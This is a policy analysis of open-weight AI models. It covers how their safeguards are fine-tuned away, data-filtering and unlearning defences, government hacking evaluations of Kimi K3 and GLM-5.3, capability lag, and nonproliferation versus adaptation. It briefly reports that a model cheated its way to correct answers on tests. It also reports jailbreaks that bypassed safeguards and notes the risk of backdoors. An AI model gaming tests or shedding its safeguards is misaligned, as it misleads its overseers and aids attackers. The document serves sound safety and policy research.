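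### What a developer gives up

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor and limit how people use it, fix its flaws, and withdraw it. If the developer publishes the weights, it loses these powers over downloaded copies, and whoever runs a copy chooses which filters to run with it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show the difference between closed and open-weight models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not roll back gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that is an open-weight model, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

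Publishing a model's weights also makes the developer's safety tests less informative. The tests cover only the original model, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that nobody has to repeat them on altered versions. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that users can also weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model to their own work.

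*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that safety training can be removed from closed models too. Researchers undid the safety training of an OpenAI model through its fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. But a company that runs such a service can notice the attempt and withdraw the altered model, which it couldn't do if the user had downloaded the weights.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

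Training a model to refuse a request leaves the underlying knowledge in its weights, so a little more training can undo the refusal. Researchers have tried to erase the knowledge from finished models, a technique called unlearning. Casper and colleagues find that even the best of these methods have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning in independent tests, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights.

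In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. They compiled a list of terms from biology papers that could be relevant to weapons, and flagged documents containing at least two of them. In one version, they discarded every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set. In another, for the last stage of training, they used a small classifier to pick out the harmless flagged documents and kept those. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

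The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, with and without the filters, and gave them multiple-choice questions about the filtered subjects. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the original test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

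The researchers next attacked their own models by training them on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid one of those other methods but did not affect the filtered models.

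This is a large improvement, but the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200s, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost about $100 at the $3 an hour that Epoch AI assumed for an H100. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing time, since the biology data and tests they used came from a collection that had cost more than $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous material should be even harder to assemble, which would stop many amateurs but probably not a state.

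Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing knowledge. When the researchers gave the filtered models a relevant scientific abstract, the models answered questions about it well. Adding one of the unlearning methods helped, but none of the defences held up against fine-tuning combined with a supplied text. A model that can search the internet might therefore make up for much of what its training left out, although the user could also search for it directly.

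Filtering training data is less suited to hacking than to biology. A model can be a good general assistant without knowing much virology, but repairing a flaw in a program takes largely the same knowledge as exploiting it. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. They also note that filtering worked poorly in a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and that it does little against general tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can pick up from almost any text.

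Nobody knows how well these methods work on a model like Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The evidence on size is mixed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested models with up to 1.8 billion weights and removed individual words or parts of words from the training data instead of whole documents. At the largest size, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to undo this filtering as to undo unlearning. But as models grew, restoring the missing knowledge took less text relative to the computing power used in the original training.

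Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a way to reverse that trend, at least in small models. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they adjusted the model once to make it worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how much medical text an attacker needed to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one:

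| Number of weights | Filtering alone | Filtering and negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 390,000 tokens |
| 224 million | 120,000 tokens | 470,000 tokens |
| 521 million | 120,000 tokens | 1.58 million tokens |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 tokens | 2.09 million tokens |

The advantage grew from about three times to twenty times. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as twenty novels, and any medical library holds far more. The models also lost some ability in biology, the most closely related subject that the researchers wanted them to retain.

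Another method concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the network during training, so the developer can remove that part before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that this produces two models from one training run. A developer could publish the version without that part and offer the full one to vetted laboratories.

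### How well Kimi K3 can hack

The British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before its weights came out. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of test.

The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then, scored 24 per cent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that neither open-weight model achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

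The second test uses a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | None reported | 6 and 7 for the best two |

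Kimi K3 was therefore well behind the best closed models. But the institutes tested the American closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, to measure their maximum capabilities, whereas customers get them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal could reasonably prefer Kimi K3 to a stronger model that refuses some of the work and whose provider may close his account.

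A success rate of one in ten also understates the risk, because an attacker can try again. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one full-length attempt on the same network costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten attempts with Opus 4.6 would cost about $850, much less than 20 hours of an expert's time on most pay scales.

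A real company would be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained a route its designers had deliberately left open. Nine failed attempts on a real network could well alert someone. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it has a way in.

The assessment may also understate what the model can do now. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they published before anyone could download it and fine-tune it for hacking. The assessment does not cover biology or chemistry.

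### The case for publishing weights

The loss of control that worries security officials is useful to many honest users. A researcher with the weights can look inside the model, change it and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. AISI's transparency team relies on this access for some of its work. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 with allowing independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. With a closed model, researchers can study only what the developer lets them see, and the developer can replace the model halfway through a study.

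Many companies use open-weight models mainly for privacy, since they can keep their records on their own machines. They can also adapt a model to a language or specialised task that its developer has no commercial reason to support.

Open weights let many companies sell the same model, so they compete on price and service. The open-weight models in AISI's tests were much cheaper to run than closed models of similar ability, though part of that difference may come from how the models are built rather than from their openness. The wider economic benefits are hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software contributes about 2.2 per cent of GDP in the long run, but they acknowledge that few studies cover open-weight AI itself.

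Open models can also help defenders. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Defenders who run their own models do not have to reveal their weaknesses to an outside supplier or worry that a filter will mistake their work for an attack. Open models help most when they are nearly as good as the attacker's. A defender with early access to a stronger closed model would often do better.

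Independence has become a much stronger argument for open-weight models since Anthropic's foreign customers lost their access in June 2026. But a country that downloads a model still needs the chips to run it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a count in which only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and 30 of those countries offer AI chips. Smaller open-weight models run on ordinary computers, but they are much less capable than frontier models.

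Woodward and Rogoyski regard open weights as better insurance than most people assume, but also as more politically exposed. A downloaded model does not improve, and in a few years it may be a poor substitute for the frontier models of the time. A country that relies on Chinese releases for its next model has shifted its dependence from one foreign supplier to another.

### Marginal risk

The two sides of the debate over open-weight models often misunderstand each other because they compare the models with different things. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that policy should depend on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing technology. For example, a model that can explain how to break into a computer may add little risk if the same explanation is already in a textbook.

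"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes assessing the added risk from open models in stages. An analyst names a specific threat, then asks how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, assesses whether defences could adapt, and states what remains uncertain. For phishing, showing that a model writes convincing emails is not enough, because criminals already wrote them, and email filters and browser warnings stop many of them whether a person or a model is the author.

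When they applied this to published studies, they found too little evidence to say how much open models added to the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons, which does not mean the added risk was small. They found clearer evidence of harm from open image models, which people used to make sexual images of others without their consent. That problem has since grown. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

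The US government reached a similar position in 2024. *MAIAM* describes a report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The agency recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and to act later.

The 2024 conclusion no longer fully holds for hacking. In a direct government test, a downloadable model carried out a complete attack on a simulated network and did more than its downloadable predecessor. The assessment did not compare people using different tools, so it does not show how much further a moderately skilled criminal gets with Kimi K3 than with GLM-5.2, ordinary hacking tools or a paid account on a closed model. For biology, the published research on open-weight safeguards mostly uses harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge,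 so it provides little evidence about the actual risk.

How much risk a new model appears to add depends on the baseline. Kimi K3 completed six more steps than GLM-5.2 in the simulated network and scored eight percentage points higher on ExploitBench. An official might well consider that too little to justify a ban. But if each later model is compared only with its predecessor, every release could look acceptable while the total risk becomes very large. A government could avoid this by also comparing each model with those available on a fixed date, or by setting an absolute limit, such as the ability to complete the attack when defenders are present.

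Marginal risk also depends on how strong defences are at the time of release. If software makers have already fixed the flaws that a model can find, publishing the model adds less risk. Publishing it six months earlier might have done much more harm, which is an argument for delaying some releases without banning them.

### Where restricted users go

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access without offering an alternative pushes people towards unsupervised options, which may include unapproved tools, foreign providers or smuggled chips. It cites a survey of 302 heads of cybersecurity by the research company Gartner, in which 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools.

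The survey shows that bans are hard to enforce, but it covered office workers who used public services such as chatbots for convenience. We can infer little from their behavior about what a criminal would do if a developer withheld its weights. The smuggling cases are evidence that people evade chip controls, which are a different kind of restriction.

The argument works best for limits on closed models. If a programmer in Paris loses access to Anthropic's service and downloads Kimi K3 instead, she moves from a supplier that checks for misuse to a model whose use nobody checks. A rule that keeps new weights off the internet doesn't reduce supervision in this way, because people who run downloaded models on private machines are already unsupervised. Some of them would move to a hosted service and become easier to supervise.

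Many companies use open-weight models through cloud providers, which can see who their customers are and close accounts. If Western providers had to stop hosting Chinese models, some customers would switch to an American model. Others would run the Chinese one themselves or rent it from a provider in another country, so the rule would reduce supervision of the users most determined to keep the model.

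Restrictions therefore need to come with a reasonable alternative. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests subsidised access to monitored cloud services, but acknowledges that people who want to avoid monitoring would still go elsewhere. The paper prefers hardware controls, but even if they work, replacing the chips already in use would take years.

### Tying openness to tests

Several proposals try to address the risks of open weights without banning them. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. They observe that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

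*MAIAM* has a more detailed proposal, which divides models into three groups. Simple models for learning would have open weights. More capable ones for research and business might have open weights or require registration. For models at or near the frontier, vetted organisations would get access through a hosted service, and nobody could download the weights. A regulator would judge each model by its capability, its independence from human control, the field it is used in, and its purpose and safety record. The strictest of the four results would decide its group.

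Under this scheme Kimi K3 would almost certainly have stayed closed. But "near the frontier" describes a model's rank, not its danger. The rule would keep the best model closed even if all frontier models were harmless, and it might eventually allow the release of a dangerous model that had fallen behind. The direct tests for weapons and hacking skills that *MAIAM* also recommends would be a better basis for the decision.

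Such tests should cover versions of the model that an attacker could make by removing its refusals and training it further. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported results from hostile fine-tuning before release. They also warn that there is no standard way to run the tests. A model that resists one form of tampering may not resist another, so a good result doesn't prove that the model is safe.

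A developer could also release a model in stages. Casper and colleagues discuss keeping part of the network on the developer's server, tying the model to approved hardware, or publishing it in encrypted form. None of these methods is ready for a frontier model. The encryption methods, for instance, can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

The simplest way to stage a release is to offer the model through a hosted service first and publish the weights later. Moonshot did this eleven days apart, which gave the British and American institutes time to test the model. A rule could require a longer interval and make publication of the weights depend on the test results. The EU's law comes closest to such a rule because its open-source exemption does not cover the most capable models, but developers still assess their own releases under it.

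If only Western countries adopted any such rule, American and European developers would publish later or not at all, Chinese developers would keep publishing, and users who want open weights would have even more reason to choose Chinese models. The rule would still help if a Western developer were about to publish a model clearly more dangerous than any already available. It would achieve much less for models that only match what a Chinese company has already released, and regulators could exempt those.

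### American policy on Chinese models

In 2025 American officials mostly saw open weights as an opportunity. Özcan and colleagues describe growing support in the White House for making the United States a leader in open-weight models. The tone of the debate changed with the launch of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington that day, and within weeks the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models.

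The industry is divided over open weights, largely according to what each company sells. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI earns its money from closed models, although it has also published open ones. *MAIAM* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that favour keeping frontier models closed, and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face among those that support open weights. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who wants to run a downloaded model, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models.

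As of early December 2026, the United States does not appear to have adopted a general restriction on Chinese open-weight models. Its framework for testing frontier models reportedly exempts open-weight models.

The government could most easily restrict the models by telling its own agencies and contractors not to use them. It could go further and forbid American cloud companies to host them or American businesses to build products on them. Stopping private individuals from downloading a file available worldwide would be nearly impossible.

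Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would not achieve any of this directly, because Americans could still download its models. The Commerce Department has a separate power to prohibit technology from foreign adversaries, which it used in 2024 to ban the sale of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. That power rests on an emergency law with an exception for "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. The exception might also cover published weights, although no court seems to have decided this.

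These measures would do little against proliferation, because Kimi K3 would remain available to criminals and foreign governments, who do not follow American procurement rules. The better arguments for a restriction concern American users. Casper and colleagues note that models which pass through many hands are more exposed to backdoors, hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and can trigger later. A bank may be unable to detect a backdoor even though it has all the weights. Officials may also want to deny customers and influence to Chinese developers, especially developers they accuse of copying American models.

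However, a ban would raise costs for American companies that use these models lawfully and make it harder for researchers to study the models that attackers are likely to use. A rule limited to sensitive systems, such as power grids and military networks, would address most of the backdoor risk while burdening companies and researchers much less.

### If China stops publishing

China could also cut off the supply of its models. Many Western users count on Chinese developers to keep publishing weights, and in October 2026 China drafted new export controls. If Beijing required a licence to release weights abroad, it could decide which Chinese models the rest of the world may download, much as Washington decided in June who could use Anthropic's models.

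Such a requirement would not affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have. A European company could keep running and adapting its copy, but it might never get the next version or a corrected one. Countries that had chosen Chinese models as insurance against an American shutdown would lose the most.

Western security officials might partly welcome a Chinese licensing rule, which could keep new hacking tools from criminals far more effectively than any American rule on the same models because it would apply before publication. But Beijing would presumably act in its own interests, and it could withhold a model for commercial advantage or supply it only to friendly governments.

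China also has reasons to let its developers keep publishing weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after presenting Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Publishing the weights allowed companies with more chips to run the model and spread it abroad. As long as American controls keep those chips scarce in China, Chinese developers will struggle to win as many foreign users through their own services.

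## How long a restriction can hold

A government that keeps a closed model from foreign users, or arranges for vetted companies to get it first, gains an advantage that largely ends when another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Researchers call the delay between the two models the capability lag, and most estimates from 2026 are between two and eight months.

### Estimates of the capability lag

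Researchers measure the lag by giving many models the same tests and finding the first closed model that scored at least as well as a given open-weight model. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

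The British institute, AISI, looked only at hacking and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as capable overall as one released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as one released four months earlier.

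Two estimates are newer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, with earlier closed models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a general index. Its figures run to 3 December and include Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

| Source | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
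| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, with some unpublished tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | The best since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General ability; hacking | 6 months; 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks; simulated networks | 4 months; almost 7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
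| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 175 days at release |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimated gap between DeepSeek's V4 Pro and American models depends heavily on the tests used. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old, whereas CAISI's put it level with one that was eight months old. On three public mathematics contests, V4 Pro scored 96 to 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100, so those contests are of little use for comparing the two. On an unpublished CAISI test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A developer cannot train a model on questions the developer has never seen, and CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results.

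CAISI combines the scores with a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time, so a delay of only eight months can mean a large difference in ability.

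A model can also be close to the frontier overall but far behind in hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the shortest lag in the table, but it never completed the first step of a test that the security company Hacktron describes in *php2shell*. Hacktron gave five models a working attack on PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and asked them to adapt it to a particular server. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 succeeded in three and a half hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six, while GLM-5.3 had not succeeded after more than 20. The test covered only one flaw, but UK AISI and CAISI had also found the earlier Kimi K3 well below the frontier in hacking.

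Other hacking tests show a smaller gap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports tests by the company Vals in two simulated networks, where a restricted OpenAI model met about 81 per cent of the objectives and a DeepSeek model met 73 per cent. In the harder network, OpenAI's model scored 27 out of 31 and DeepSeek's scored 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

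Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. His figures therefore understate the time a vetted company had if it got a model before the public. The lag grows by a day for every day without a better open-weight release, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

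Most importantly, the lag is measured only at levels that open-weight models have already reached. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that GLM-5.2, which scored 51, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Fable 5 had already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag does not measure how long an open-weight model would take to reach that score. AISI gave a similar warning about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were much better at hacking than earlier models.

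GLM-5.3 was an early test of that warning. Z.ai released it in August 2026, four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks by itself, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. But it may not build them as well as Mythos Preview does. Barry's lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from the start of 2026, before Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multistage attacks set by the security company Irregular, which had first seen this kind of progress in a closed model from December 2025.

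Defenders should probably plan for the shorter estimates, because an attacker does not need a model as good as Mythos Preview if a weaker one can already break into the target system.

### How compute thresholds age

Laws that use training compute to identify dangerous models face a related problem, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, the time until a smaller run can match a larger one is:

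years = log(larger run ÷ smaller run) / log r

The American state laws apply above 10^26 FLOP and the EU's presumption of systemic risk above 10^25. A cluster just under the American limit on rented chips can complete about 3×10^24 FLOP in four months. The table shows when each of the smaller runs could match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | With 10^25 FLOP | With 3×10^24 FLOP |
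|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 years | About 6 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 3.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2 years |

Nobody knows the rate precisely. The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, an almost threefold fall each year. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, so the rate in the sixfold row is slightly faster than this range. The paper measured how well models predicted text between 2012 and 2023, and the rate might be different for hacking or biology.

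Individual models show even larger differences. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025 scored 142.0 after an estimated 3.3×10^25 FLOP of training. Three months later, a new version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 142.2 with about an eighth as much compute. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 with perhaps 5×10^26 FLOP, and six months later, in January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with an estimated 5.8×10^24. Epoch AI calls the Grok figure speculative, but even if the true figure were a tenth as large, Kimi K2.5 would still have used much less compute.

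These pairs do not measure the yearly rate, because the companies differ in skill and data, and some may have learned from a rival's model. But they show that a compute threshold can miss a model that outperforms one it covers. Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4, but only GPT-4 is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

Distillation makes the problem worse because a student model's compute total normally excludes the compute used to train its teacher. A developer can therefore benefit from a training run of 10^26 FLOP while its own model stays far below the threshold.

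Thresholds also miss the compute used to run a model. Many recent models do better if they can reason for longer or try again. AISI let models process up to 100 million tokens in each simulated attack. A model that uses 50 billion of its weights for each token needs about 100 billion operations per token, so an attack takes roughly 10^19 FLOP, ignoring the extra computation that long texts require. That is a ten-millionth of a 10^26 FLOP threshold. Even if the law counted this compute, thousands of attempts would add little to the total, though they may determine whether the attack works.

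A legislature could lower the compute threshold every year, but it would soon be regulating many small companies with harmless models. Testing what a model can do is more accurate, but a regulator still needs a simple rule for deciding which models to test. Compute may remain useful for this, since the largest training runs are the most likely to produce abilities nobody has seen before.

### The access effect and the performance effect

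Falling training costs help the richest developers as well as their poorer rivals. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* by distinguishing two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that each developer can train a better model with the same budget.

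Suppose one developer can train with 10^25 FLOP and another with 10^27, and a new method makes training three times as efficient. The smaller developer can now build a model that used to take 3×10^25 FLOP, and the larger one can build a model that used to take 3×10^27. The larger developer is still ahead, and may extend its lead if its budget is growing faster. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that the cost of the most advanced training runs grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

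Pilz and colleagues conclude that large developers will usually discover dangerous abilities first, which gives governments some warning before those abilities spread. Rivals can catch up if they obtain the leader's methods or if extra compute stops improving the models. Running a capable model also becomes cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier models from a year earlier or less. Chip controls and identity checks at cloud companies can do very little once a capable model runs on such hardware.

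A continuing lead at the frontier helps defenders when they can use a better model to counter a worse one. If defenders use the best closed model to find and fix a software flaw before attackers can exploit it with an open-weight model, the open-weight model does less harm. But if a model is good enough to help someone make a dangerous virus, a better model elsewhere does not make the virus less dangerous.

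### Nonproliferation or adaptation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments should keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as they restrict the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They want governments to know where advanced chips are, developers to guard model weights, and models to have safeguards that are hard to remove. Their argument is strongest where attacking is much easier than defending, because society then cannot just wait for better defences.

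Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, disagrees in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The first developer to reach a new ability usually spends a great deal, but the cost then falls quickly. To keep the ability from spreading, a government would have to control more and more people and computers, which would eventually require very intrusive surveillance. She calls the time before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and thinks governments should use it to prepare.

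In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) describe how society could prepare. It can make a harmful use less likely, defend against it when it happens, or limit the damage afterwards. For a hospital facing ransomware, that could mean prosecuting the criminals, updating its software and keeping backups the attackers cannot reach. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, so they disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues less than Toner does.

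The dispute depends largely on whether controls can delay an ability for longer than it takes to build defences against it. If they can, governments can accept that the ability will spread and prepare for it. Otherwise, they have a strong reason to extend the delay, even if that has serious drawbacks. American controls alone cannot extend it much while Chinese developers publish strong models. By Raschka's figures, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American one.

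### Patching software

Software is the most favourable case for adaptation, because a company can sometimes find a flaw, fix it and distribute the fix within days. Fasano and colleagues say the partners who received Mythos Preview early found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. According to a study summary reproduced by Mediafax, 13 large American companies in the early-access programme disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than would otherwise have been expected, or roughly 36 more per company each month. The study compared them with 267 Chinese technology companies, which could not join.

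The true effect may be smaller. Anthropic chose the companies, and when the researchers compared them with 26 large companies from outside China, the gain fell to about 40 per cent. The study also counted disclosed flaws rather than computers that are now safe.

Fixing a flaw can even help attackers for a while. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes changes to its code before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 this public information. The model identified what the fixes were for and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files from anyone who opened the attacker's web page. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla now plans to spread out related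 fixes so that an attacker has fewer clues at any one time.

Old systems are a bigger problem. The flaws behind Hacktron's PHP test affected software used by about 69 per cent of websites whose programming language is known. The maintainers fixed the flaws, but Hacktron expects some systems to stay vulnerable for months or years because their owners lack staff or cannot interrupt a service. A lag of four to seven months is long enough to patch a browser that updates itself, but may be too short for a hospital with equipment that nobody has updated since it was installed.

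The damage so far has been smaller than many people feared. By 26 October there was no convincing public evidence that attackers had widely exploited the PHP flaws. Each server needed its own version of the attack, and criminals cannot always turn stolen data into money. A few weeks earlier, Lambert (2026) had argued in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had been public in April. After a wave of serious disclosures that some called "Black October", he largely kept that view but was less sure about the word "fine", because the repairs would be expensive and the security teams doing them were already under strain.

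His argument supports adaptation more than it supports releasing everything at once. The Mythos partners had months to make repairs before GLM-5.3 arrived, so the calm that followed does not show what would have happened without that time.

### Defending against biological weapons

Biological defence takes much longer. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine almost eleven months later. That was exceptionally fast and built on years of earlier research. A year after the authorisation, more than four in ten people worldwide had still not received a dose. Vaccine developers also usually need to know which pathogen they are facing, so, unlike a software company, they cannot finish the work during the lag.

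Some protections do not depend on which pathogen is spreading. Governments can stockpile masks, monitor sewage for new diseases and improve ventilation in public buildings, though the ventilation work could take decades. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers request, and a law could require this within months. The law would work poorly if buyers could use an unregulated supplier abroad.

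There is much less evidence on how quickly dangerous biological abilities spread between models. AISI says its results on hacking support no conclusions about other fields. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models already outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models it tested, but it measured only whether the models answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. An attacker would also need materials and practical skill, which no model can supply by itself.

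The case for nonproliferation is therefore much stronger in biology. If defences take years to build and a single failure could kill very many people, it makes sense to filter dangerous material out of training data and keep the riskiest models closed, even if that inconveniences researchers. But judging by the compute table, such controls may hold for only a few years, so governments would still need to start building defences now.

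### How the time was used in 2026

In April, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to improve their basic security. The British and American testing institutes published how far open-weight models lagged behind the frontier, which helped defenders see how little time they had.

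Practical help came more slowly. The June executive order was issued eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and its testing framework was not complete until August, the same month Z.ai released GLM-5.3. There appears to be no public count of how many of the rural hospitals and other small organisations named in the order received help, or how many flaws they fixed.

Companies did most of the visible work. Anthropic and its partners looked for flaws in widely used software, and a researcher in OpenAI's programme for vetted security experts found the PHP flaws and helped to fix them. This protects many people outside both programmes, because they use the same browsers and operating systems. It does less for an organisation with unusual or outdated software and nobody to install a fix. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes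 a critic of open-weight releases who says that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change their tactics in a week.

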